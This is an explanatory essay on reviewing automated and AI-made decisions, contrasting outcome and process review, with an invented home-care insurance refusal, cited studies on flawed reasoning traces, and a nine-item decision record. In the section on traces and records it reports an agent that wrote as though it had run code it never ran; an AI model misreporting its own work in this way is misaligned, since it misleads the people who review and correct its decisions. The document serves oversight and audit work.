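# Reviewing the reasoning behind AI decisions: what a usable protocol requires

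## Automated decisions, reasoning traces and the people who review them

An automated decision is a decision about a particular case that a computer system makes wholly or largely by itself, such as whether an insurer pays a claim, which applicant gets an interview, or how much home care the state will fund for an older person. Many of these systems don't use artificial intelligence, but a growing number do. Health insurers have for years used AI to process claims after the care had taken place. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026), they now also use it in deciding which patients to flag, which treatments to approve in advance and what care to recommend. Semuels's *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (2026) reports that some insurers use AI to deny care, and that patients can use it to contest the denial.

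Reviewers can check such a decision in two ways. Outcome review means checking whether the decision turned out to be right, while process review means checking whether the steps and reasons that led to it were sound. The two can lead to different conclusions. An insurer may correctly refuse a claim for a bad reason, and careful reasoning may produce a wrong answer because a document in the file was false. How much process review is possible depends on what the system leaves for reviewers to read.

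### What different systems leave behind

A rules-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. Australia uses one to set the level of publicly funded home care an older person receives. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then applies rules from section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 and assigns one of eight levels of ongoing support, as The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* explains. The health department insists that this is not AI. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the department describes it as a rules-based algorithm, not a machine-learning model.

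When a system follows written rules, a reviewer who has the answers, the rules and the result can work through the case by hand and check whether the same level comes out. Outsiders often lack the rules, though. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, found that public information did not adequately explain how the answers produce the results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had published information about the algorithm earlier that month, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could reproduce results from it. The Ombudsman reviewed the process without testing whether the clinical results were correct, and still concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably.

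Reproducing a result also doesn't show that it was right, because a system can apply the wrong rule without error. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* describes how Australian agencies unlawfully cancelled job seekers' income support after the law changed but their computer system did not. A reviewer who only reran the old rules would presumably have confirmed those cancellations.

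A statistical score comes from a formula that developers fit to past cases. The simplest formulas multiply each input by a weight, add up the products and turn the sum into a number, such as the estimated chance that a person will reoffend. The organisation then treats people above some cut-off differently from people below it. Someone reviewing a single score can see the inputs, the number and sometimes the weights, but no argument. A weight reflects how a feature correlated with the outcome in past cases, which does not explain why the feature should count against this person. Reviewers therefore tend to look for patterns across many people. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how the news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a score that the US justice system uses to predict reoffending, and found bias against defendants of colour.

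Patterns in results can also mislead. Patients' families are suing the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm it used in connection with care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that appeals overturned more than 90 per cent of claim denials, according to *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026). Potter (2026) notes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that social media posts have described the system as an AI with a 90 per cent error rate. If that figure comes from the appeals, it excludes uncontested denials, and the people who appealed may well have had stronger cases. The plaintiffs needed internal documents to learn how the algorithm worked, and in March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand them over.

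Rules and scores also overlap. According to messages that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, the home-care algorithm was built on data from over 22,000 assessments. A rule that looks like a policy choice may therefore be partly a statistical finding, and a reviewer who wants the reason for it has to examine the data.

A language model is an AI system that produces text. Given a claim and a policy, it can write a decision. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. A model may also use tools to search, open a document or run a calculation, then continue from the results. Engineers call such a system an agent. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as one call to the model or to a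 tool, and a trajectory as the sequence of steps from the question to the final answer. Trajectories can be very long. One of the paper's agents accumulated over 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) while answering a single question about a motor race.

A language model gives reviewers far more to read than a rule or a score does. Some of it looks like plain-language reasoning, but researchers doubt how far that reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

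### Trace, summary and record

Often the organisation that uses a model cannot read the trace either. It gets a shortened account called a reasoning summary. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. A different model writes the summary, and on the newer models customers receive one only if they ask for it. On several of those models, prompting for the internal reasoning as part of the answer may lead to a refusal. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy. Customers can see how many tokens the model used for reasoning (1,024 out of 1,186 in one sample response) and can request a summary, but they cannot see the reasoning tokens. OpenAI's sample summary is in the first person ("I'm looking at a straightforward question"), so a reader could easily mistake it for the trace.

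One exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Developers who run them on their own machines can read the raw chain of thought and pass it on, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. An organisation's choice of model therefore partly determines what reasoning it can review.

The trace is part of the decision record, which is everything stored about one decision, including the inputs, the system's version and settings, the sources it consulted, the output, any human edits and the times. Some laws require organisations to keep parts of this record. The items other than the trace matter because a trace can contain false statements about the work. In the study by Gritta and colleagues, an agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini wrote as though it had run code to add up some numbers, but it had run none. Someone reading only the text would have had no reason to object, while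 someone who also had the log of tool calls could have seen that the code was never run.

### Audits, benchmarks and single decisions

Verma and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation of a system or organisation, usually against standards fixed beforehand. They distinguish auditability from explainability. A system that nobody can fully explain may still be auditable if its owner keeps documentation and logs and lets an outsider examine them. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, emphasises independence and suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be the better word when a product team examines its own product. He also distinguishes audits before release, which use tests that imitate the expected use, from audits after release, which can examine what the system actually did.

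Auditors typically feed a model inputs and look for patterns in the outputs, which they can do without reading the reasoning behind any decision. An audit can include process review, but many do not.

A benchmark is narrower still. It measures how often a system is right on a fixed set of tasks with known answers. This rate helps a buyer choose between systems but is of little use to someone whose claim has just been refused. A system that is right 97 per cent of the time gets 300 decisions in 10,000 wrong, and nothing marks which ones. One well-reasoned decision is also poor evidence about the other 9,999.

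For the question about the motor race, Gritta and colleagues wrote twelve yes-or-no questions about the steps an agent should take, and gave the more important steps more weight. An agent built on GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 on these but got the answer wrong, because it reasoned wrongly about which drivers to count. An agent built on the larger GPT-4.1 scored 84 and got the answer right, but it added up the points in its own text when the protocol required a calculation tool. An ordinary benchmark would have recorded only that the first agent failed and the second succeeded. This is one case from a small study of twenty tasks, but it shows that the agent with the higher score for its steps can be the one that gets the answer wrong.

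Test results also become outdated. When the Ombudsman criticised the Australian home-care tool, the department cited 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 later assessments. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

### Who needs a review

A person affected by a decision wants to know why it was made and how to get it changed. A public inquiry into Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients debt notices with no human involvement in individual cases, recommended giving people subject to automated decisions a route to review and plain-language explanations, and making the rules and algorithms public. The Ombudsman found that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had not complied. An explanation is also less useful if nobody is allowed to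 act on it. Under staff guidance from November 2025, which the department later released, assessors should not use the override function to move a person from one level of ongoing home support to the next. When the Ombudsman opened the investigation, the Australian Human Rights Commission called human oversight, transparency and review essential in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

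The organisation that runs the system instead wants to know whether the system follows the organisation's policy and where it most often goes wrong. The organisation has the fullest access and can fix the problems it finds. However, Verma and colleagues observe that the public does not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations rarely publish the results.

A regulator asks whether the organisation acted lawfully, usually across many cases at once. In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies examine certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) surveys the federal and state consumer protections that apply to AI in insurance claims in the United States. A refusal can follow the insurer's policy exactly and still break the law, so a regulator cannot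 simply use the insurer's criteria.

Outside evaluators, such as academics, journalists and audit firms, want to know whether a company's claims about its system are true, but they have difficulty getting access. According to Diakopoulos, they need at least to be able to enter inputs and observe the outputs, and for some purposes they also need the model's internal parameters, source code or training data. They cannot reverse a decision, so someone else has to use the information they produce.

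### An invented example: a refused claim for home care

The insurer, the claimant and the documents in this example are fictional. An insurer uses a language model to approve or refuse claims for home care, and the model makes 10,000 decisions a month. The model has one tool that retrieves the policy and another that opens documents in the claimant's file.

Under the policy, the insurer pays when two conditions hold. The insured person needs physical help from another person with at least two of five daily activities: bathing, dressing, eating, using the toilet, and moving between bed and chair. A doctor must also expect the need to last at least 90 days.

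The claimant is a 79-year-old woman who has broken her hip. Her file contains a doctor's letter and a nurse's assessment. The model opens the policy and both documents, and writes this trace:

> The policy requires a need for physical help with at least two of the five activities, expected to last 90 days or more. The doctor's letter gives four months, so the duration condition is met. According to the nurse's assessment, she needs physical help with bathing, so this counts. She dresses and eats independently, and she manages the toilet alone with a rail. Her daughter lifts her from bed to chair every morning and evening, so this need is already covered. That leaves one activity with which she needs help, which is below the threshold of two, so the claim should be refused.

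The insurer then writes to her that she needs help with one activity and that the policy requires two.

Nearly everything in the trace is correct. The model's statement of the policy is right, every fact matches the file, four months is longer than 90 days, and one is less than two. The error is in the words "already covered". The policy requires that she need another person's physical help, and she plainly does, since her daughter lifts her out of bed. The model instead tested whether she has a need that nobody is meeting yet. Under the correct condition the count is two, and the insurer should pay.

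A reviewer who compares the trace with the file will find no discrepancy. To catch the flaw, the reviewer has to compare that one phrase with the wording of the policy. A reasoning summary might make even this impossible. "Confirmed the expected duration, then counted the activities and found one of the required two" is a fair summary of the trace, but it doesn't mention the daughter.

Suppose instead that the doctor had expected a recovery within six weeks. The refusal would then have been correct and would have passed an outcome review, but the trace would have contained the same faulty sentence, and the model could have repeated the error in the next claim. If one claimant in fifty depends on a relative's help in a way that decides the claim, and the model makes this error each time, the insurer wrongly refuses 200 people a month. The model may instead make the error only occasionally,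 perhaps when a nurse names the relative who helps. A reviewer who has read only one claim cannot tell how often it occurs.

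## Reviewing the result and reviewing the reasoning

In the home-care example, the same flaw (treating the daughter's lifting as "already covered") could lead to a wrong refusal or a right one. Sound and flawed reasoning can each lead to a right or wrong result, which gives four combinations.

| Reasoning | Result | In the home-care example | Verdict of outcome review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | The model counts both bathing and lifting, and the insurer pays | Passes the decision |
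| Sound | Wrong | The model applies the policy correctly to a forged doctor's letter | Flags the decision, though the reasoning was not at fault |
| Flawed | Right | The model treats lifting as "already covered", but the need will last only six weeks | Passes the decision and misses the flaw |
| Flawed | Wrong | The model treats lifting as "already covered", and the need will last four months | Flags the decision |

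Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, counted these combinations in solutions by three advanced models. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists and AI models looked for the first false step in each of the 237 solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements. In 130 solutions, both the answer and the reasoning were right. In 24, the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, and in 83 both were wrong. No solution reached a wrong answer through sound reasoning.

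Other tests give very different proportions. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports at least one flaw in the reasoning behind 67.2 per cent of right answers and none behind 18.7 per cent of wrong ones. These proportions depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes a panel of AI models that distinguished fatal defects from lesser ones in a model's solutions to a 2026 mathematics competition. Solutions with the right answer had an average of 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal, while those with the wrong answer had 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal.

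### One stroke-risk score, reached in two ways

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed clinical example in which flawed reasoning reaches the right result. A 58-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Two models calculate his CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which helps doctors decide whether a patient needs drugs to prevent blood clots. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease and female sex, and two for an earlier stroke. Age adds one point from 65 to 74 and two from 75. The man's notes record high blood pressure and diabetes, so the correct score is 2. Both models reach that score and recommend the drugs.

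One model goes through all eight rules and takes each fact from the notes. The other model's trace has four flaws:

- To apply the rule for patients of 75 and over, it compares 75 with the man's weight (85 kg) and then with his creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function (1.4). It awards no points, which is correct only by luck.
- It skips the rule for ages 65 to 74.
- It infers high blood pressure from the raised creatinine, although the notes state the diagnosis outright.
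- It checks vascular disease and sex in a single step when it should have applied two separate rules.

Huang and colleagues also identify changes that would expose the flaws. If the man were 75, his true score would be 4 but the flawed method would still give 2. If his creatinine were normal, the method would miss his high blood pressure and give 1.

These flaws are not equally serious, though Huang and colleagues call all four critical. Checking vascular disease and sex together does no harm as long as the model gets both facts right. For a 75-year-old with this man's conditions, the age error would make the score wrong but probably wouldn't change the treatment, since the model already recommends the drugs at a score of 2. Missing the high blood pressure could change the treatment. A reviewer who only counted flaws would overlook these differences.

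### Does flawed reasoning fail when the facts change?

The argument for reviewing the reasoning has three premises: flawed reasoning that reaches a right result will fail when the facts change, reviewers can detect the flaw, and preventing those failures is worth the effort of detecting the flaw.

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, found that small models often reach right answers for bad reasons, so the claim about changed facts matters in practice. The study covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough to run on consumer hardware. The models answered mathematics problems, science questions and questions that required facts from several documents, producing 10,734 reasoning traces. Some traces came from runs in which the models received relevant documents or instructions to check their own work.

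Three other AI models judged each reasoning step as correct (1 point), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Advani averaged these points and classed a reasoning trace as flawed if its average was below 0.8. By that measure, 50 per cent of Mistral-7B's right answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 55 per cent for Llama-3-8B and 69 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B.

These shares depend heavily on the cut-off, and fewer traces would have counted as flawed with a lower one. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flawed traces and avoiding false alarms. At 0.8, a four-step trace with one wrong step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step trace with one wrong step averages 0.8 and passes. A ten-step trace can pass with two wrong steps, even if one of them decides the answer.

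It is also unclear how the judging worked. The main text lists GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges and describes the three-level scale, but the appendix lists DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models and gives a prompt that allows only "yes" or "no".

Advani warns that some of the conclusions may not apply to larger models. The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues suggests that at least the shares do not. Of the 154 right answers they collected, only 24 (16 per cent) contained an error, even though they counted any false statement, including one that the model later corrected. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and Yeadon and colleagues did not count an incomplete justification alone as an error.

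Training helps explain why a model can be right for bad reasons. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) compared feedback on the final answer with feedback on each step of a mathematical solution. Uesato's group found that both methods led to similar numbers of right answers, but step-by-step feedback left fewer errors in the reasoning behind those answers. Lightman's group found that step-by-step feedback produced a better model for picking out correct solutions.

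Developers of well-known reasoning models nevertheless went on to reward mainly the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5 as examples. This training does not penalise a bad argument that reaches the right answer. Some researchers have since returned to rewarding the reasoning too, as in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026).

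*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether written reasoning still works when the facts change, which none of these counts measures. It took 1,500 traces for school mathematics problems, altered each problem, and checked whether the procedure in the original trace would also produce the right answer to the new version. Traces that had reached the right answer passed 77.9 per cent of the time, and those that had reached a wrong answer passed 7.2 per cent of the time. So roughly a fifth of the right answers came with written reasoning that did not work for the altered problem, though some of that reasoning may have been incomplete rather than wrong.

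In a more controlled experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained very small language models on artificial school mathematics problems, for which a program can check every step. Some models learned from reasoning traces that belonged to unrelated problems. On problems of the kind they had trained on, these models got 82 per cent of answers right, though the reasoning they wrote was unrelated to the problem. On longer problems their accuracy fell to about 17 per cent, barely better than always answering zero.

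That result supports the premise, but another from the same study counts against it. The researchers trained other models on traces with the words scrambled in roughly the first tenth of the sentences. None of the traces these models wrote passed the checks, yet the models did as well on longer problems as models trained on clean traces (60 per cent against 58 per cent on the longest). An invalid trace was therefore not a reliable sign that a model would fail.

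The errors that Yeadon and colleagues found in the 24 right-but-flawed solutions were also mostly harmless. Eight occurred while the model was exploring an approach or were later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of these, the model had to say whether a resonance frequency rises or falls for a violin with a mute on its bridge. It argued that an amplitude falls and answered "down", which happens to be correct for the frequency too.

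The premise therefore needs a weaker form, which is that flawed reasoning fails when there is a change in a fact that the flaw affects. A reviewer who finds a flaw should be able to name such a fact, as Huang and colleagues did with the patient's age and creatinine. If the reviewer can't think of one, the flaw may not matter.

### Can reviewers find the flaw, and is it worth the cost?

To find a flaw, a reviewer usually has to check the trace against the material it reasons about, as well as read it carefully. On the longest problems that Puduppully and colleagues set, a model trained only on valid traces gave an invalid trace with 31.6 per cent of its right answers. About half of those invalid traces had correct arithmetic and no undefined terms, so a reviewer could find the error only by comparing the trace with the problem. Usually, a step had used the wrong quantity. The home-care refusal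 has the same kind of error, which shows only when a reviewer compares it with the policy.

Experts who have the question in front of them can find many such errors, though they often disagree about where the error is. Asking a small model to check itself doesn't seem to help. In Advani's study, instructions to critique or verify the reasoning made it worse in 78 per cent of the conditions. Reviewers also can't find a flaw that the model never wrote down, so detection depends on how faithfully the trace reflects what produced the answer.

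A review is worth doing when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that a decision contains a serious flaw that nobody would otherwise notice, *s* is the chance that a reviewer catches the flaw, *L* is the loss that catching it prevents, and *c* is the cost of one review, including time wasted on false alarms.

Suppose that 2 per cent of the home-care insurer's decisions are wrongful refusals caused by the "already covered" error, that a reviewer catches the error three times out of four, and that a review takes 20 minutes. The insurer would then catch the error about once every 67 reviews, or 22 hours of work. That time is well spent if the insurer then corrects the model's instructions and prevents 200 wrongful refusals every month, but it corrects only one decision if the error was a one-off.

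Right answers without a valid argument were rarer among the physics solutions, at only 2 of 154, so a reviewer with the same skill would have to read about 100 right answers to catch one. Expert time is also scarce, and Yeadon and colleagues could have physicists read only 174 of the 237 solutions.

The case for reviewing the reasoning is strongest when the same flaw affects many decisions, because finding it once can prevent many failures. The case is weak for isolated errors with small consequences.

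### When nobody can check the result

Reviewers can judge a decision by its outcome only if they learn the outcome in time, and for many decisions they don't. The home-care policy covers needs that last at least 90 days, so a prediction about duration takes three months to test. If the insurer refuses the claim, it will probably never learn how long the claimant needed help, because it has no further reason to ask. Similarly, employers never see how the applicants they rejected would have done the job.

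Whether an outcome is missing depends partly on the decision. An insurer that pays a claim it should have refused may discover the mistake when it checks later invoices, but it learns of a wrongful refusal only if the claimant complains or appeals. If the insurer improves its system using only the errors it discovers, the system may get better at not paying claims it should refuse while still refusing claims it should pay.

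People can also disagree about what the right result was. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged the official answers to 16 of them incorrect or physically defective. They dropped other questions because more than one answer was defensible. One question about metal fatigue required the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The official answer used ten million, but one million is equally standard. An outcome review would have marked a well-reasoned solution wrong for using one million. Even an exam with answers written by experts has this problem, and decisions about care or employment will have it more often.

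Chance also makes it hard to judge reasoning by its result. A doctor who gives a patient a 70 per cent chance of recovery within six weeks hasn't necessarily made a mistake if the patient takes four months. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how governments ask intelligence analysts to predict events that may be inherently unpredictable, then blame them for both missed threats and false alarms.

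### The case for judging by results

The main objection to process review is that people care about results. A well-reasoned refusal would still leave the woman with the broken hip without the help she needs at home.

When the right answer is available, comparing it with the system's answer can also identify flawed solutions more accurately than reading the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how well a check of the final answer alone would separate 107 solutions that contained an error from 130 sound ones. It would flag the 83 flawed solutions with wrong answers, miss the 24 with right answers, and pass all the sound ones. The average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed is 0.888. They also had eight AI models read the solutions without knowing the right answers, and the best of them, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.844 on the same measure.

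Process scores are noisier than outcome scores, and they can reward text that merely looks good. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a graduate economics exam given to 38 language models, with a misleading detail added to some questions. The detail damaged the substance of the models' reasoning but left its form intact, including the explanation and apparent coherence, so a reviewer who gave marks for clear structure would have missed the damage.

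Some evidence suggests that reviewers can avoid this trap. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, an AI judge scored mathematical traces with deliberately planted flaws. Wordy traces without real content were on average over four times as long as any other kind, yet scored only 0.29 out of 1. However, planted flaws may be easier to recognise than the ones models produce themselves.

A process score may also measure how closely an agent follows a procedure that matters little to the result. On fifteen public test questions, Gritta and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini 70 out of 100 for following the recommended steps, and one built on o3-mini only 44. The GPT-4.1-mini agent answered five questions correctly and the o3-mini agent six. This gives little reason to use the process score as a substitute for accuracy, though a difference of one question doesn't show that following the steps does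 harm.

Accuracy can also be a poor measure of reasoning. Ai, He and Guo (2026), in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, studied methods that save computer memory by discarding parts of what a model has stored about its own reasoning. On difficult mathematics and science questions, the methods that preserved the most correct answers tended to leave the fewest of those answers with valid reasoning. On clinical calculations, models with compressed memory could remain fairly accurate but became worse at rejecting a false value that the researchers inserted into the reasoning trace. An engineer who chose a method by accuracy alone could easily pick one that makes the model easier to mislead.

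An organisation should compare results with known answers wherever it has them, because this takes little effort and catches most serious errors. Reviewing the reasoning takes more effort, but it is worthwhile for decisions whose results are missing, late or open to dispute, and for flaws that are likely to recur.

### Holding people to account for process or for outcome

Psychologists have studied a similar choice in managing people. The US National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) defines accountability as who must answer to whom for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Process accountability requires people to justify how they reached a decision, while outcome accountability makes them answer for how it turned out.

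*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews the laboratory experiments, following an earlier review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999). Process accountability did better in most of the experiments. People who expected to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing project. Their probability estimates were also better calibrated, meaning events they called 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time.

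Patil and colleagues doubt that these benefits carry over to real organisations. Participants in most of the experiments did not know which methods the evaluators preferred, so they had to find an approach they could defend to anyone. Employees usually do know, so they can follow the approved procedure without much thought and point to it when the result is bad. The experimenters may also have treated the process group with more respect, since they often interviewed its members about their thinking while offering the outcome group only a bonus for accuracy.

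Later research on forecasting was more favourable to outcome accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They found that outcome accountability had long-term benefits in uncertain and changing conditions. A likely reason is that forecasters who answered only for accuracy were free to abandon standard methods that had stopped working.

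*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation, found, however, that accountability in general did not improve performance on tasks with a large element of chance and sometimes made it worse. Tetlock supervised the dissertation and co-wrote both the review and the tournament study, so the evidence comes largely from one research group.

For automated decisions, these findings apply most directly to the people who configure a system and review its output. The forecasters in the tournament could learn from their mistakes because they found out what had happened, but the home-care insurer's staff mostly don't find out, at least for refusals, so outcome accountability would teach them little. Process accountability suits their situation better, but it could turn into the box-ticking that Patil and colleagues describe. The insurer can guard against this by checking,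 in cases whose results it knows, such as decided appeals, whether decisions with high process scores were right more often. If they weren't, the criteria need changing.

### Scoring the reasoning before seeing the result

An organisation that uses both kinds of review has to keep one from distorting the other, because people judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, demonstrated it with 21 real cases of anaesthetic complications. They wrote a second version of each case that changed only the injury, replacing a mild, temporary one with a severe, permanent one, or the reverse.

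Cooper (1992) explains in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* that the reviewers were 112 anaesthetists, each of whom saw only one version of any case. They were about 30 per cent more likely to judge the care substandard when the injury was severe, even though the care described was the same. This happened whether the researchers had made the injury more or less severe.

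AI models that review reasoning have a similar weakness. Yeadon and colleagues gave their eight reviewing models the right answers and warned them that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The share of solutions that the models flagged rose by 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong. It fell by 8 points when the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, though this fall could be due to chance. Knowing the right answer helped the models only with solutions they could fault by comparing the two answers.

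The researchers then gave seven of the models false answers, presented as correct, and left the solutions unchanged. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong answer, the models flagged errors 66 points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. Models had previously found the exact faulty step without help in 177 instances, but they now passed 98 of those solutions. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, the models flagged it 58 points more often, and in 83 per cent of the newly flagged cases they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning.

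A bad result is some evidence of bad reasoning, especially if the record is incomplete, so it isn't irrational to take the result into account. But if a reviewer already knows the result, their score mixes evidence from the result with evidence from the record, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

Reviewers should therefore score the reasoning before they learn the result. They can then see the result and record a second judgement. The physics study offers some support for this order. The reviewing models identified the exact faulty step in 26 per cent of flawed solutions without the right answer, 38 per cent when they had it from the start, and 42 per cent when they gave a verdict before seeing it and then looked again. The second look may account for part of that gain. The models also withdrew some correct objections after learning that a solution's answer was right, so the first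 score should be kept.

Reviewers need to see the system's decision, but at first they should not see any evidence about whether it was correct, such as an appeal ruling, a complaint or a reference answer. When Yeadon and colleagues showed the models one step at a time and hid everything that followed, including the conclusion, the models identified the faulty step in only 20 per cent of flawed solutions. That test changed several things at once, but it gives no reason to hide the conclusion.

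Hiding the result is often impossible in a hospital, where a patient's death may be the reason for the review. It is easier with automated decisions, because software can withhold the appeal ruling until the reviewer has submitted a score. The choice of cases can still reveal the result. If reviewers know that every file comes from a successful appeal, they know each decision was overturned, so the organisation should mix in files on decisions that nobody has contested.

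## The record needed to reconstruct one decision

Reviewers can score the reasoning behind a decision only if the organisation saved that reasoning, and the material it was about, when it made the decision. By the time a claimant appeals, for example, an insurer may have revised its policy, rewritten the model's instructions and switched to a newer model. Rerunning the claim shows how the system treats it now, which may differ from how it treated the claim originally. Even an unchanged language model can answer the same question differently each time.

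### What the record must hold

A decision record needs nine items, because each settles a question that the others leave open.

| Item | What the home-care insurer would store | What a reviewer can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The claim, the doctor's letter and the nurse's assessment, as the model received them | Whether the model misread a fact or never had it |
| Output | The model's decision and its draft of the letter | What the model decided, as opposed to what the insurer sent |
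| Model version | The exact identifier of the model that ran | Which other decisions came from the same model, and which test results apply to it |
| Instructions and settings | The text that told the model how to decide claims, and the options that staff had chosen | Whether the insurer or the model introduced an error |
| Retrieved documents | A copy of the policy wording that the model opened | Whether the model misapplied the policy or correctly applied an old one |
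| Tool results | Each call to a tool and what came back | Whether the model did the work that its text describes |
| Reasoning trace | The full text, or a summary labelled as a summary | Which step went wrong |
| Human edits | Who approved or changed the decision, and the wording before and after | Whether a fault came from the model or from an employee |
| Times | When each of these events happened | Which policy and instructions applied, and whether the employee had time to read the file |

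The model's instructions are easy to overlook, but a reviewer can't tell from the trace alone whether they caused an error. Suppose the insurer had told the model to count only needs that nobody is meeting. The model would then have been following its instructions when it treated the daughter's lifting as "already covered", and the trace might have looked the same. The insurer would have to correct the instructions and reopen every refusal made since it introduced them. If the instructions matched the policy, the model made the error by itself, and the insurer would need to find out how often that happens.

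The record needs copies of retrieved documents, since a link to the policy will open whatever version is current at the time of review. It also needs a separate log of tool results, because a model's text can be wrong about what the model did, as with the agent that wrote as though it had run code. Timestamps can show what people had time to read before they acted. If a claims officer approved the refusal eleven seconds after the model produced it, she can't have read the nurse's assessment.

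### Rebuilding one case against the clock

An organisation may not discover gaps in these records until someone asks for them. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (Bouzoukas, 2026, in The Regulatory Review) proposes checking earlier with a proof drill, in which staff from several departments try to reconstruct one recent AI-influenced decision from stored records within a fixed time. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, with the limit depending on the risk. The drill should produce a compact file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end.

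The file has four parts:

- The events: the input that started the case, the system's output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times.
- The system in force: the model version, its instructions, the settings that mattered and the approval of any important change.
- The information that shaped the outcome, with its origin, in a form that a reviewer can verify.
- Responsibility: who was in charge of review, which checks took place, how the system was performing at the time, and what the organisation changed afterwards and why.

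The four requirements don't include the reasoning trace, so a file could meet all of them and still leave a reviewer unable to check the reasoning. A drill for process review therefore has to require the trace as well.

Bouzoukas borrows the idea of drills from cybersecurity, where organisations run exercises to test whether people can carry out a written plan. The essay gives no results from real drills, so the case for them rests mainly on that comparison. They at least take little effort to try. A regulator could ask for one file and see whether the organisation can produce it without improvising. Bouzoukas would treat a failure as a weakness to repair and retest, since an incomplete file doesn't prove wrongdoing.

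Suppose a regulator asks the home-care insurer in September for the file on the woman with the broken hip, whose claim it refused in March. A claims manager soon finds the doctor's letter, the nurse's assessment and the refusal letter. The legal department supplies the policy as it stood in March. The rest goes badly:

- The settings identify the model only by its product name, and the provider has replaced the model behind that name twice since March.
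- Staff keep the instructions in a shared document and overwrite them with every change. The current text tells the model to count only needs that nobody is meeting, but no one knows when that sentence went in.
- The provider returned only a reasoning summary, which doesn't mention the daughter.

After 72 hours the team can show what was in the woman's file and that the insurer refused her claim, but it can't show why the model counted only one activity. A claims officer can still decide her claim afresh from the documents, but the insurer will have more trouble finding other people in her position. It may have wrongly refused 200 people a month since March if the faulty sentence was already there then, but the total is much smaller if someone added it in August.

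The insurer can prevent a repeat by saving a copy of the instructions with every decision and recording the exact model version. Neither change helps reconstruct the March decision, so the retest has to use a newer decision.

The choice of case affects how much a drill reveals. Recent decisions are the easiest to reconstruct because little has changed since they were made. Some drills should therefore use older decisions, near the end of the organisation's record-retention period. An organisation that picks its own case may also pick an easy one, which is a reason to have the regulator choose the case or to select it at random.

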